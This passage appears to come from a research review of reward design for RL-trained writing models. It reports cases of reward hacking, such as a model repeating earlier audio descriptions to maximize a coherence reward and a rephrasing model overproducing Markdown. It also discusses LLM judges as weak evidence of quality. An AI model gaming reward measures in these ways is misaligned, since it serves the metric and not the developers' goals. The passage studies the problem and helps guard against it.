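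Coherence rewards are also easy to exploit when they measure similarity between neighbouring passages. *READ More than What You See* (2026) rewards audio descriptions of films for fitting the descriptions before them. When no rule withheld the reward for copied text, the model repeated earlier descriptions. *RLDE* (2026), a system for editing student essays, measures coherence by the similarity between adjacent sentences. Repeating a sentence would maximize this measure, and RLDE's designers deliberately left it out of the training reward.

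Training can similarly lead models to overuse visible structure. *RePro* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that rephrases web pages, and without a specific reward for structure, the model produced too much Markdown-style text. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) puts separate rewards for length, writing quality and format on a common scale before averaging them, so that neither length nor format overwhelms quality. This limits how much a model can gain from formatting, but it doesn't make the format score better at recognizing useful structure.

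There is little evidence that human readers prefer the answers these trained models choose. In best-of-N tests, Crome's choices from 32 candidates beat an ordinary reward model's 45% to 22%, with the rest tied, and the regularized model from *reWordBench* won up to 59% of its comparisons. But LLM judges decided the winners in both tests, and if they overlook disorder, their verdicts can't show whether the chosen answers were better organized. The evidence for DocReward's choices is stronger because it comes from a human annotator, but it covers only layout.
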